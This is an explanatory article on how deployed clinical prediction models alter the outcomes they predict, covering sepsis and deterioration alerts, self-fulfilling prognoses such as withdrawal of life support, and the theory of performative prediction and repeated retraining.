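There is good evidence that sepsis alerts get patients antibiotics sooner. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, describes a randomized project with 598 emergency patients with sepsis. An automatic warning, combined with a message to a pharmacist, cut the median time from arrival to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. In a trial at a Thai hospital, alerts raised the share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. Both results concern patients who counted as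 having sepsis anyway. They show that alerts influence antibiotic treatment, which is part of the definition of sepsis, but not how many extra patients get the label as a result.

Earlier treatment can change measured accuracy even if the number of sepsis cases stays the same. Many evaluations count an alert as correct only if sepsis begins within a set number of hours, and they often date the start of sepsis from the first culture or antibiotic. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics 40 minutes earlier, the recorded start also moves 40 minutes earlier. Some cases that would have fallen just outside the window now fall inside it, so more alerts count as correct, but they also seem to give less warning.

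A related problem arises when the model alerts after a doctor has recognised the infection. The model's inputs often include the orders and test results that follow from the doctor's suspicion, so a late alert may largely repeat what the doctor knows. Suppose 50 of the 80 correct alerts on the ward came after a doctor had ordered cultures. If only the earlier alerts are counted, the model finds 30 of the 100 patients with sepsis, and its sensitivity is 30% instead of 80%. Hospitals want to know how many cases the model finds before their staff do, and the lower figure is closer to that.

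One study in the review applied a restriction of this kind. An early warning system monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and the study compared outcomes among the 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. The system's accuracy can't be calculated from this group alone, because it excludes the sepsis patients the system missed and the patients it flagged wrongly.

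Even a full evaluation restricted in this way would not remove the problem on a ward where staff can see the alerts. The restriction excludes late alerts but keeps the early ones, which could have prompted the cultures and antibiotics. All 30 patients with old kidney disease would still count as correct predictions. The restriction works best on data from before launch, when the model runs silently and its scores cannot influence what doctors order.

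### Evidence from hospitals

The size of the distortion depends on how much alerts change outcomes. The kidney-injury trials described earlier found no overall benefit. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* reports a better result from a randomized trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 hospital patients. A model estimated each patient's risk of death from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and warned physicians when the risk was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, against 4.3% in the control group. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death over time, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99), so the result was only narrowly statistically significant. The alerts seem to have prevented some deaths that the model predicted, so it would look less accurate in the alert group than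 in the control group.

A study with a weaker design found a larger reduction in deaths. In July 2026, RWJBarnabas Health (2026), a hospital group in New Jersey, announced the study, published in the journal *NEJM AI*, of the Epic Deterioration Index, a risk score built into Epic Systems' health-record software. According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, the index recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. At the 11 hospitals in the study, it automatically alerted a rapid response team, a group of critical care staff who go to patients outside intensive care, when a patient reached the highest risk category. Among 23,132 high-risk patients, the share who died in hospital fell from 23.1% before the system was introduced to 18.6% afterward.

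The study compares two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have contributed to the fall in deaths. Some of the fall seems to come from differences between the patients, because the raw figures imply a 24% reduction in the odds of death and the reduction after adjusting for risk was 18%. Adjustment covers only the differences that the researchers measured. A change in which patients count as high-risk could also have contributed. If the training that came with the alerts led nurses to record vital signs more often, for example, the index might pick up more patients with mild problems, and the group's average death rate would fall even if the alerts saved no one.

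The study also cannot separate the effect of the index from that of the rest of the programme. The researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the health record and automatic calls to the response teams. This matters less for measured accuracy, because a prevented death changes the records whichever part of the programme prevented it. Rutgers Health gives no accuracy figures for the index after launch. But if the high-risk group consists of patients in the top category, its death rate is also the positive predictive value of that category for death. That rate fell by about a fifth, and a hospital that tracked only positive predictive value would conclude that the index had got worse.

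Judged against a different outcome, the same index could seem to have improved. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, describes it as predicting any of four events: a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care, cardiac arrest or death. At the New Jersey hospitals the alerts went directly to the response teams, and the share of high-risk stays with a call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. Unless most of the extra calls were for patients who would have died or gone to intensive care anyway, the share of high-risk patients with at least one of the four events went up. On the outcome it was built to predict, the index would therefore probably look more accurate after launch, partly because its own alerts had called the teams.

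At another hospital, the same index had the opposite effect on calls and other escalations. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) covers 9,938 patients on four general medical units of one academic hospital, where an alert started a joint review by nurses and physicians. It compares patients whose scores fell on either side of the alert threshold. Patients with almost the same score should have almost the same risk, so a sudden difference in events at the threshold is good evidence that the alert caused it. The share of patients who had a response-team call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest was 10.4 percentage points lower with the alerts.

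This regression discontinuity design is stronger than a before-and-after comparison because both groups are in the hospital during the same period. But it measures the effect only near the threshold, and the sickest patients may respond differently. The two studies suggest that an alert can prevent a call to the response team if it brings a nurse and a physician to the bedside, but can add one if it goes straight to the team. Alerts could therefore raise the same index's measured accuracy in one hospital and lower it in another, depending on whom they notify.

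### How much of a poor result can treatment explain?

When a deployed model performs poorly in an evaluation, its developer can always reply that doctors prevented the events it predicted. Suppose that alerts on the ward prevent a fifth of the events among alerted patients, roughly the fall in deaths in the New Jersey study. Positive predictive value then drops from 40% to 32%, sensitivity from 80% to 76.2%, and the AUROC from 83.3% to 80.7%. To lower the AUROC by 20 percentage points, the alerts would have to prevent about 80% of those events. Successful treatment can therefore explain a modest shortfall in AUROC and a larger one in positive predictive value, but it is a poor explanation for a model that ranks patients only slightly better than chance, unless the treatment is unusually effective.

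A low positive predictive value may also just mean that the event is rare. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* describes a year in which 2,906 of 35,627 ward admissions triggered an alert. Among patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours, 1.06% had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07% of the others. That works out to about 46 arrests among all the alerted patients, or 1.6%. If nobody had responded and all of them had faced the higher rate, there would have been about 60, or 2.1%. So even if the response halved the rate, it lowered the positive predictive value by only about half a percentage point, and nearly all the alerts would have been false alarms without it.

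The true effect may well be smaller, because the study was not randomized and grouped patients by whether staff responded. A patient who had an arrest an hour after the alert, before anyone could review the case, would presumably count as having had no response, which makes responding look more effective than it was. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients, but that does not correct for how the groups were formed.

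Comparing several models on the same patients exposes them all to the same altered outcomes, but treatment may still lower some models' accuracy more than others'. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared six early warning scores using 362,926 hospital stays at seven Yale New Haven hospitals between 2019 and 2023. Three were commercial AI products, including the Epic index, and three were simple public scores that add up points. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), one of the simple scores, did better than the Epic index. Treatment could not explain this difference if it had lowered the accuracy of all six scores equally.

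But treatment may not affect two models equally. Suppose a second model runs silently on the ward and is exactly as good as the first. It also flags 200 patients and correctly flags 80 of the 100 who would deteriorate. The first model flags 64 of those 80 too. Staff see only the first model's alerts and prevent 30 events, about 24 of them among the shared patients. This leaves the silent model with 56 correct predictions out of 70 events. It now seems better than the first model only because staff did not act on its alerts. Its measured sensitivity is still 80%, while the first model's has fallen to 71.4%, and its positive predictive value is 28%, compared with 25% for the first model.

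If the Epic index was guiding care at those hospitals and NEWS was not, part of the gap could be an artefact of this kind, though this is unlikely to be the main reason. Both scores rely heavily on vital signs, so they should flag many of the same patients. The more they overlap, the smaller the artefact. A more ordinary explanation may be that the index was trained on patients unlike those in Yale's hospitals, or that its four-part outcome differs from the one an evaluator chooses.

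If an evaluation before launch, when the model ran silently, already found poor accuracy, the treatments that its alerts later prompted can't be the cause. Doctors were treating patients in that period too, as the haemoglobin example from King's College Hospital showed, so the evaluation may still understate how well the model predicts untreated risk. But doctors would have given that treatment without the model, and a hospital deciding whether to add alerts needs to know which patients will deteriorate despite it.

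## Can a model look accurate while its use does harm?

Ward alerts lead staff to treat more patients, and successful treatment makes the model look worse. Other predictions lead doctors to treat fewer patients. When ventilators are scarce, doctors may reserve them for patients who are likely to survive. The Manchester score, which predicts survival in small cell lung cancer, exists partly to spare patients with a poor outlook from aggressive treatment that doctors expect to be futile. If the withheld treatment would have helped, more of these patients die, as the model predicted, and its measured accuracy can rise. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) sets out the conditions under which this happens.

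### A cancer clinic that treats the wrong patients

In their hypothetical example, a clinic gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Experts advise the clinic to use the treatment less because of its side effects, so the clinic decides to keep it for the patients likely to live longest, for whom it considers the side effects justifiable. Researchers use the clinic's past records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model predicts a lower chance of survival for them, and the clinic stops giving them radiotherapy.

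The model's predictions are correct for patients who get radiotherapy, but fast-growing tumours respond better to it than slow-growing ones. The clinic therefore withholds radiotherapy from the patients it would help and keeps giving it to those it doesn't help. The numbers below are invented to fit these assumptions.

| | Patients | Survivors when everyone is treated | Survivors when the model decides |
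|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 100 | 60 | 60 (treated) |
| Fast-growing tumour | 100 | 40 | 20 (untreated) |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 80 |

When a model gives only two different scores, its AUROC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. The predicted outcome here is survival, so sensitivity is the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours, and specificity is the share of non-survivors who had fast-growing ones. Before the clinic used the model, both were 60%, and so was the AUROC. Afterwards, sensitivity was 60 of 80, or 75%, and specificity was 80 of 120, or 66.7%, so the AUROC rose to 70.8%. The model looks more accurate, although 20 more patients died.

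### The conditions for harm without a fall in accuracy

The formal setting has two groups of patients, one treatment that a patient either gets or doesn't get, and one outcome that either happens or doesn't. Before the model is deployed, doctors treat everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold that separates the two groups. The size of each group stays the same.

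Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful for a group if the group's outcomes are worse under the new policy than under the old one. They call a model with its threshold self-fulfilling if its AUROC after deployment is at least as high as before. This describes how well the model ranks all patients, whereas a single prediction is self-fulfilling if it makes its own outcome more likely. Their definition of harm covers only the predicted outcome, so it ignores any side effects that untreated patients avoid.

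Doctors used to treat both groups alike and now treat only one, so care changes for exactly one group. The AUROC therefore rises if the outcome becomes more common in the higher-scoring group or less common in the lower-scoring group. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues prove this in a 2023 preprint by calculating the change in sensitivity and specificity for each case. Now suppose the treatment makes the outcome more likely in both groups. The new policy either adds treatment to the higher-scoring group, raising its outcome rate, or removes treatment from the lower-scoring group, reducing its rate. The AUROC can't fall in either case.

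Whether patients suffer depends on which of the two changes took place. If the outcome is survival and everyone used to get an effective treatment, using the model takes it away from the patients with the worse outlook. As a result, some patients die who would have lived, and the AUROC rises. This can happen even if the treatment helps both groups equally. If radiotherapy had raised survival by 20 percentage points in both groups, the clinic's records would be the same as in the table, because patients with slow-growing tumours get it in both periods.

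These conditions don't depend on the model's original accuracy. A model with a high AUROC in past data, even data from several other hospitals, can cause harm in this way as easily as a poor one. Past accuracy measures how well the model predicted outcomes under the old treatment policy, and the harm comes from changing that policy.

To see how often the problem might arise, van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated the AUROC before and after deployment for many combinations of risk, group size and treatment effect. Their main results include only treatments that help on average, since regulators rarely approve others. Deployment could do harm while the AUROC rose, even without extreme treatment effects or large differences in effect between the groups, and some increases exceeded 10 percentage points. The calculation used no patient data, so it doesn't estimate how many real models have this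 problem.

### Why a fall in accuracy can be good news

A model's accuracy can also fall while its use does good. Suppose the clinic had treated nobody at first. Sixty patients with slow-growing tumours and 20 with fast-growing ones would survive, and the AUROC would be 70.8%. If the clinic then used the model to give radiotherapy to the patients at highest risk of death, 40 patients with fast-growing tumours would survive instead of 20, but the AUROC would fall to 60%. A manager who judged the model by its AUROC might withdraw it, and 20 more patients would then die. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call this case "beneficial self-defeating".

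A change in AUROC therefore has no fixed meaning. In this setting, its interpretation depends on whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now.

| Patients treated with the model | Patients treated before | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Those with a good predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with a high predicted risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
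| Those with a high predicted risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The hospital ward belongs in the last row because successful treatment lowered its AUROC. If the alerts had instead led to a treatment that raised the event rate among alerted patients from 40% to 50%, the AUROC would have risen from 83.3% to 86%.

The table is reliable only if nothing but the treatment policy has changed. The milder infection described earlier would lower the ward's AUROC just as much, even if the model helped no one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues acknowledge that a low AUROC after deployment may only mean that the model doesn't suit the new patients. They suggest using the table to look for harm from models that hospitals have already deployed without a proper test, but advise against relying on it for new models.

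The table also applies only if doctors previously treated everyone or no one, which is rare. Suppose a hospital has 200 patients, half with a good prognosis and half with a poor one, and enough of a drug for 100. It used to treat a random half of each group, but with a model it treats all the good-prognosis patients and none of the others. The good-prognosis group now does better and the poor-prognosis group worse, so the AUROC rises. If the drug adds 10 percentage points to survival in the good-prognosis group and 30 in the other, the hospital gains 5 survivors and loses 15. If the effects are reversed, it gains 15 and loses 5. The AUROC rises in both cases, so a rise doesn't show whether the policy saves lives overall. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave starting policies that treat only some patients to future work.

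### A model that stays calibrated

The AUROC measures only ranking, but checking calibration would reveal the harm in the cancer clinic. The model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and only 20% of them survive once the clinic stops treating them. This gap is a warning sign, provided the hospital asks why survival fell and doesn't just lower the prediction to 20%.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a model that is perfectly calibrated on past data and that doctors then use to treat one group and not the other. They prove that the model stays calibrated only if, for each group, either the treatment didn't change or the treatment has no effect on the outcome. They conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions.

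The proof is short. Let π₀ and π₁ be 1 if doctors treat a group before and after deployment, respectively, and 0 if they don't. Let p₁ be the probability of the outcome with treatment and p₀ the probability without it. The change in the group's outcome rate is

(π₁ − π₀) × (p₁ − p₀)

A model that was calibrated before deployment stays calibrated only if one of the two factors in this product is zero. Both were nonzero on the ward, so the model lost its calibration.

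The result is weaker with many inputs instead of two groups. Suppose treatment cuts the risk from 40% to 20% for half of the ward's 200 alerted patients and raises it to 60% for the other half. If staff treat all of them, 80 patients deteriorate, as before, and the model is still calibrated at 40%. But treatment has prevented 20 deteriorations and caused 20 others, which would matter to a hospital that could tell the two kinds of patient apart. The total number of deteriorations still can't change if the same kinds of patient get the same predictions and the model is calibrated in both periods, because a calibrated model's average prediction equals the event rate.

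Even this holds only if nothing else changes. Suppose a more dangerous infection raised the untreated risk of alerted patients from 40% to 64%, and treatment still prevented 37.5% of their deteriorations. Then 40% of them would deteriorate, and the model would look perfectly calibrated. A hospital that took stable calibration as proof that the model was useless would switch it off, even though its alerts were preventing 48 deteriorations among 200 patients.

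"Not useful" also means only that the predicted outcome didn't improve. Suppose the cancer clinic used its model to withdraw radiotherapy from patients with slow-growing tumours, whose survival it doesn't affect. Their survival would stay at 60%, the model would stay calibrated, and 100 patients would avoid the side effects. The theorem covers this case because the treatment effect is zero, but the patients would surely find the model useful.

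The result also does not apply to a model that is calibrated only after deployment. Such a model can change care and still give accurate forecasts, as with the earlier forecast of 33.3%, which already included the effect of the treatment it prompted.

### Withdrawal of life support

The most serious example comes from intensive care, although the forecast there usually comes from doctors and their tests, not a deployed model. Many patients whose hearts have been restarted remain in a coma. If doctors expect no meaningful recovery, they and the family may decide to withdraw life support, and most deaths in this group follow such a decision. Suppose a test gives a poor prognosis to 100 patients, of whom 5 would wake if treatment continued. If doctors withdraw treatment from all 100, all of them die, and the test looks right every time in the hospital's records. Its positive predictive value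 is actually 95%, but more data from that hospital would not reveal the 5 errors.

In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how many patients who died after cardiac arrest might have recovered with continued treatment. Of 2,391 comatose patients at one centre in Pittsburgh, 1,431 had died after withdrawal of life support, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Three or four specialists from an international panel of 38 reviewed each of these cases and estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital if treatment had continued. At least one specialist put the chance at 1% or more in 913 cases (63.8%), and all of them did in 227 (15.9%).

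The figure of 63.8% overstates the likely number of lost recoveries. It includes every case in which at least one reviewer in the group put the chance of recovery at 1% or more. All the reviewers agreed on a chance of at least 5% in just 70 cases, and of at least 10% in 18. The patients also include 564 who died of organ failure or another arrest, some of whom would have died whatever doctors decided. On the other hand, the reviewers knew that each patient had died, which may have made them more pessimistic, and much of what specialists know about recovery comes from hospitals where doctors withdraw treatment early. The study can't show who would have lived, but it does show that experts often disagreed about patients who are recorded simply as poor outcomes.

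The timing is also worrying. Half of the withdrawals for poor neurological prognosis in Elmer's data came within 76 hours of the arrest, while a quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a review of research on severe brain injury, notes that the Neurocritical Care Society recommends waiting at least 72 hours. It also describes cases in which doctors delayed withdrawal to allow organ donation and the patients survived and recovered well.

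One way to test the forecasts is to study patients whose treatment continued. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still comatose after three days and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. After a year, 68 had died or were severely disabled. A single test was not always reliable, because 5 of the 29 patients who later did well and had a recorded reflex test had lost their pupil and corneal reflexes in the first week, a standard sign of a poor prognosis. But no patient with two or more unfavourable results within 14 days had a good outcome.

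This is good evidence that doctors who combine several tests and wait are seldom wrong, but it isn't conclusive because only 33 patients did well. If combined tests wrongly predicted a poor outcome for 9% of patients who could recover, a sample of 33 would still contain no errors about 4% of the time. The study also left out 39 patients whose doctors withdrew treatment early. These patients' test results were at least as bad as those of patients with poor outcomes. Goetze and colleagues think this suggests that self-fulfilling forecasts are not the main explanation for their results, though they accept that they can't rule this out.

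A deployed model could make the problem more systematic. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine one used to decide who may receive extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine does the work of the lungs. Hospitals offer it only to patients with a predicted survival of at least 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. A single doctor may make an exception or change their mind as the technology improves, but a fixed cut-off treats every such patient the same way.

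### Risk models that learn from treated patients

The 9% in the ECMO example could be the chance of survival with ECMO, without it, or under whatever mixture of care past patients received. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) argues that doctors often mistake one of these for another. Someone choosing a treatment would ideally know the risk with it and the risk without it. Most models estimate neither, because past records already reflect treatment, as in the haemoglobin example, and may not capture why doctors gave it.

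If developers ignore treatment, the model predicts risk under current care. Researchers once built models of death from pneumonia to identify patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Patients with asthma had a low risk in the data, probably because hospitals had treated them intensively. Sending them home would have removed the care that kept their risk low. This case falls in the third row of Van Amsterdam and colleagues' table, where harm lowers the AUROC. Monitoring might therefore have caught the problem, but only after patients had died. QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, has a subtler form of the problem. Its developers ignored statins that people started during follow-up. A person may therefore have a low score because similar people later took the drug, and their risk without it may not be low.

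Adding treatment as an input doesn't solve this. PREDICT, a model based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, includes blood-pressure medication as an input. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes the medication, it gives a five-year risk of cardiovascular disease of 15%. If a doctor changes only the medication entry to "no", the predicted risk falls to 11%. That doesn't mean she should stop taking it, because people on the drugs are more likely to have had high blood pressure for years, which raises their risk and isn't included in the model.

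Training only on untreated people would give her roughly the same 11%, since untreated people tend to be healthier. A model trained only on treated patients lacks data on untreated ones. EuroSCORE, a model of death after heart surgery, was trained only on people who had the operation, so it may not apply to patients whom surgeons would have turned away. A review of ECMO models found that all 58 studies included only patients who had received ECMO, although 11 of them aimed to help doctors decide who should start it.

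A single risk estimate can sometimes be enough to guide a treatment decision, as van Geloven and colleagues point out. If a patient's risk without treatment is 2%, treatment can't lower it by more than 2 percentage points. If a patient's chance of survival with ECMO is 9%, ECMO can't add more than 9 points, and a hospital short of machines may reasonably give priority to someone else. But if the 9% comes from past transplant patients who mostly didn't get ECMO, it sets no such limit, and survival with the machine might be far higher. The cancer clinic did estimate survival with treatment, because all its past patients had received radiotherapy. But 40% survival left plenty of room for a benefit, and the clinic wrongly took a worse prognosis to mean a smaller benefit.

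### What accuracy-based validation does cover

Researchers who validate models on accuracy can reasonably reply that doctors without a model still have to judge risk, and may do it worse. Even *Against reflexive recalibration*, which argues for a causal approach to calibration problems, accepts that risk models can improve on clinicians' judgement and on crude risk groups.

Accuracy also matters directly when patients at higher risk benefit more from treatment. If a statin cuts everyone's risk of a heart attack by a quarter, a 20% risk falls by 5 percentage points and a 4% risk falls by 1. Ranking people by untreated risk then also ranks them by benefit, so a more accurate model helps doctors give the drug to the people who benefit most. Van Amsterdam and colleagues themselves expect cholesterol-lowering drugs to help high-risk patients more. This reasoning holds if the treatment reduces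 risk by a similar proportion in everyone, the model estimates risk without the treatment, and doctors treat the patients at highest risk. It fails for ECMO because, as Balcarcel and colleagues note, the machine may be futile for patients with end-stage heart failure who can't have a transplant but may benefit transplant recipients despite their high risk of death.

Validation on past outcomes is most reliable when the prediction doesn't affect anyone's care. Balcarcel and colleagues accept that a model used only to estimate the probability of an event may not need causal methods. A hospital can use such a model to estimate next week's bed needs, or to tell a patient what usually happens to people like them under current care. These predictions are meant to describe outcomes, so accuracy is the right test as long as current care stays the same.

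A forecast meant only to inform can still change the outcome. A patient who learns of a 15% risk of heart disease may stop smoking. In intensive care, a forecast that doctors share purely as information may lead a family to agree to end treatment. The patient's death is then no longer independent evidence that the forecast was right, and validation has to rely on patients whose treatment continued despite a similar forecast.

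## What happens when the model is retrained on data it has changed?

When a deployed model's measured accuracy falls, the usual remedy is to retrain it on more recent cases. This works well if the world has changed for reasons unrelated to the model. But if a hospital model's own alerts changed the outcomes, the new version learns what happened to patients whom staff treated because of the old version. Once the hospital switches to the new version, staff respond to different predictions and the outcomes change again. Repeated retraining may settle on one model, alternate between two, or produce a worse model each round.

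### Stable and optimal models

To analyse retraining, Perdomo and colleagues start from a loss function ℓ(z; θ), which measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on a case z, consisting of inputs and an outcome. With squared error, for example, a prediction of 40% for a patient who deteriorates has a loss of (1 − 0.4)², or 0.36. Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average loss on a fixed distribution of cases. Perdomo and colleagues instead use D(θ), the distribution that results from deploying the model itself:

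PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z follows D(θ)

The performative risk of a model with parameters θ is its average loss on the data that results from deploying it. "Risk" here is the statistical term for average loss, not a patient's risk. Because θ appears in both the loss and the data distribution, changing the model changes both its predictions and the cases that test them. The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk.

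An organisation can't calculate the performative risk of models it has never deployed, because it doesn't know what data they would produce. What it usually does is deploy a model θₜ, collect the resulting data and fit the next model to them:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z follows D(θₜ)

Perdomo and colleagues use the term repeated risk minimization for repeatedly retraining a model on the data that results from deploying its previous version. A model is performatively stable if this retraining leaves it unchanged.

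A hospital can check whether a model is stable by deploying it, retraining once and comparing the two versions. Checking whether a model is optimal is much harder because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, it requires comparing the model with every other possible model, each evaluated on the data it would produce.

### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Each toss comes with an input X, which is either 1 or −1, and the chance of heads is

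P(heads | X) = 1/2 + μX + εθX

The number μ is the effect of X on the coin when there is no forecast, and ε is how strongly the forecast itself affects the coin. The model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX. P(X) never changes, so an input monitor can't detect this concept drift.

Let μ and ε both be 0.2. With no model in use, a toss with X = 1 lands heads 70% of the time, so the best value of θ is 0.2. Deploying that model raises the chance of heads to 74%, and retraining then gives a θ of 0.24. The next two rounds give 0.248 and 0.2496. Each retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ, and the sequence approaches μ / (1 − ε), which is 0.25. At θ = 0.25, the model predicts heads 75% of the time and the coin lands heads 75% of the time, so the model is stable.

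The performative optimum is μ / (1 − 2ε), or about 0.333. At this value the model predicts an 83.3% chance of heads, but heads come up only 76.7% of the time. Its squared error is still lower than the stable model's, at 0.183 against 0.188. The more extreme forecast pushes the coin further from 50%, which makes it easier to predict, and this gain outweighs the error in the forecast. Retraining in the usual way after deploying the optimum would move θ to 0.267 and then 0.253, back toward 0.25.

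The formulas also work for a self-negating forecast, which has a negative ε. If ε is −0.2, retraining gives 0.2, 0.16 and 0.168 before settling at 0.167. The optimum is lower, at 0.143. It forecasts a 64.3% chance of heads when the true chance is 67.1%, because a stronger forecast would bring the coin closer to 50% and make it harder to predict. Low error can therefore come from making outcomes more predictable, which is a particular worry when a platform can steer its users.

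### When retraining converges

Retraining the coin model works because the forecast has only a weak effect on the coin. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result under three assumptions.

- The distribution map is ε-sensitive. If two models differ by some distance, the data they produce differ by at most ε times that distance. The measure for data is the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, counting how much probability has to move and how far.
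- The loss is β-jointly smooth. The gradient, meaning the slope of the loss as θ varies, changes by at most β for each unit of change in the model or in the case.
- The loss is γ-strongly convex. It curves upward everywhere at least as much as a parabola with second derivative γ, so it has a single, well-defined minimum.

If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to the same stable model from any starting point.

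For the proof, take two models θ and θ′ and retrain each on the data it produces, which gives G(θ) and G(θ′). By sensitivity, the two datasets differ by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖. By smoothness, this difference changes the gradient of the average loss by at most β times as much. By strong convexity, the minimum moves by no more than the change in the gradient divided by γ. Together these steps give

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) × ‖θ − θ′‖

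When εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together. By the Banach fixed-point theorem, retraining from any starting model then converges to the same stable model, which further retraining leaves unchanged. For the coin, β and γ are both 2, so the distance to the stable model should shrink to at most a fifth of its previous value each round. The actual distances are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002, which shrink at exactly that rate.

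Perdomo and colleagues also show that convergence can fail if any one of these conditions doesn't hold. Their counterexample for strong convexity uses the loss βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and an outcome y that always equals εθ. If the deployed θ is positive, the outcome is positive, and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Deploying θ = −1 makes the outcome negative, so retraining gives θ = 1, and the model alternates between −1 and 1 forever. This happens however weakly the outcome responds to θ.

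Retraining can also fail because people respond too strongly to the predictions. Suppose that 1,000 people would visit a beach if nobody forecast a crowd, and that every 10 visitors in the forecast keep 15 people away. A forecast of 400 is stable, because 600 people stay away and 400 come. But if the first forecast is 500, only 250 people come. If the retrained model then forecasts 250, 625 people come, and if the next forecast is 625, about 63 come. Each retraining moves the forecast further from 400.

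Smaller updates would help the beach forecaster. Moving only halfway from the old forecast to the observed number gives forecasts of 500, 375, 406 and 398. This works because the forecast is self-negating, so each full update overshoots the stable value. If a forecast instead drew in 15 extra visitors for every 10 it predicted, small updates would also move away from the stable value, but more slowly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining by single small steps also converges, but only for weaker responses than their main theorem allows. They leave open whether this gap is real or a by-product of their method of proof.

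The condition on ε guarantees convergence even in the worst case, so retraining may converge without it. In the simulation with loan applicants who change their inputs, retraining converged within a few rounds for small values of ε, although only the smallest, 0.01, met the condition. For large values it never converged. The theorem also assumes unlimited data in every round, and with finite samples retraining only gets close to the stable model.

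### Alerts that stop and start

A ward with a fixed alert threshold can't meet the condition for any value of ε, because a tiny change in the model can produce a large change in the data. If the reported risk drops from 30% to 29.9%, the alerts stop and the event rate jumps from 25% to 40%.

Suppose the hospital retrains the ward's model every month on the previous month's patients and keeps the threshold at 30%. The table tracks the 200 high-scoring patients each month.

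| Month | Risk the model reports | Alerts | Patients treated | Deteriorations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | – | No | 0 | 80 (40%) |
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 150 | 50 (25%) |
| 2 | 25% | No | 0 | 80 (40%) |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 150 | 50 (25%) |
| 4 | 25% | No | 0 | 80 (40%) |

Each version is correct for the month it was trained on and would pass a test on held-out patients from that month. Once in use, each version is wrong by 15 percentage points. The ward averages 65 deteriorations a month, compared with 50 if the hospital had never retrained the model. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise, so repeated retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 indefinitely.

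Training on all the data, including data from before launch, only slows the cycle. The estimated risk falls from 40% to 32.5%, 30% and then 28.75%, so the alerts stop in the fourth month. The 80 deteriorations in that month raise the estimate to 31%, and the alerts return. After that, they stop for one month in every three, while the estimate stays near 30%, which matches neither the risk with alerts nor the risk without them.

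Whether a stable model exists depends on the alert threshold. If the threshold is 25% or lower, a model that predicts 25% is stable because it keeps raising alerts and patients keep getting treatment. If the threshold is above 40%, a model that predicts 40% is stable because it never raises an alert. No model is stable at thresholds in between.

In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) study this kind of replacement in a more general causal framework. They use "naive updating" to mean fitting a new risk score to outcomes that the old score influenced, then replacing the old score with the new one. The new score is miscalibrated because its training data were shaped by interventions that the old score prompted, and those interventions end when the old score is replaced. They show that after many such updates the scores may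 converge to a point where they "predict their own effect", or may alternate between two values, as on the ward. They argue that neither result is desirable.

They also show that performance can get worse even when the methods for fitting the model improve. If a small ward has only 20 high-scoring patients in a month with alerts, chance alone would produce six or more deteriorations about 38% of the time. The retrained model would then estimate the event rate at 30% or more, and the alerts would stay on. With 200 such patients, the estimate is more precise and reaches 30% only about 6% of the time. The larger ward therefore has a better estimate of the 25% event rate but is more likely to lose its alerts.

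### Why a stable model need not be good for patients

When retraining does converge, the result may at least be nearly as accurate as possible. Let L be the most that the loss can change for each unit of change in a case. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, if the distribution map is ε-sensitive and the loss is γ-strongly convex,

distance between the stable model and the optimum ≤ 2Lε/γ

If outcomes respond weakly to predictions, the two models are close. For the coin, with θ between 0 and 1, the upper limit on the distance between them is 0.4, and the actual distance is 0.083.

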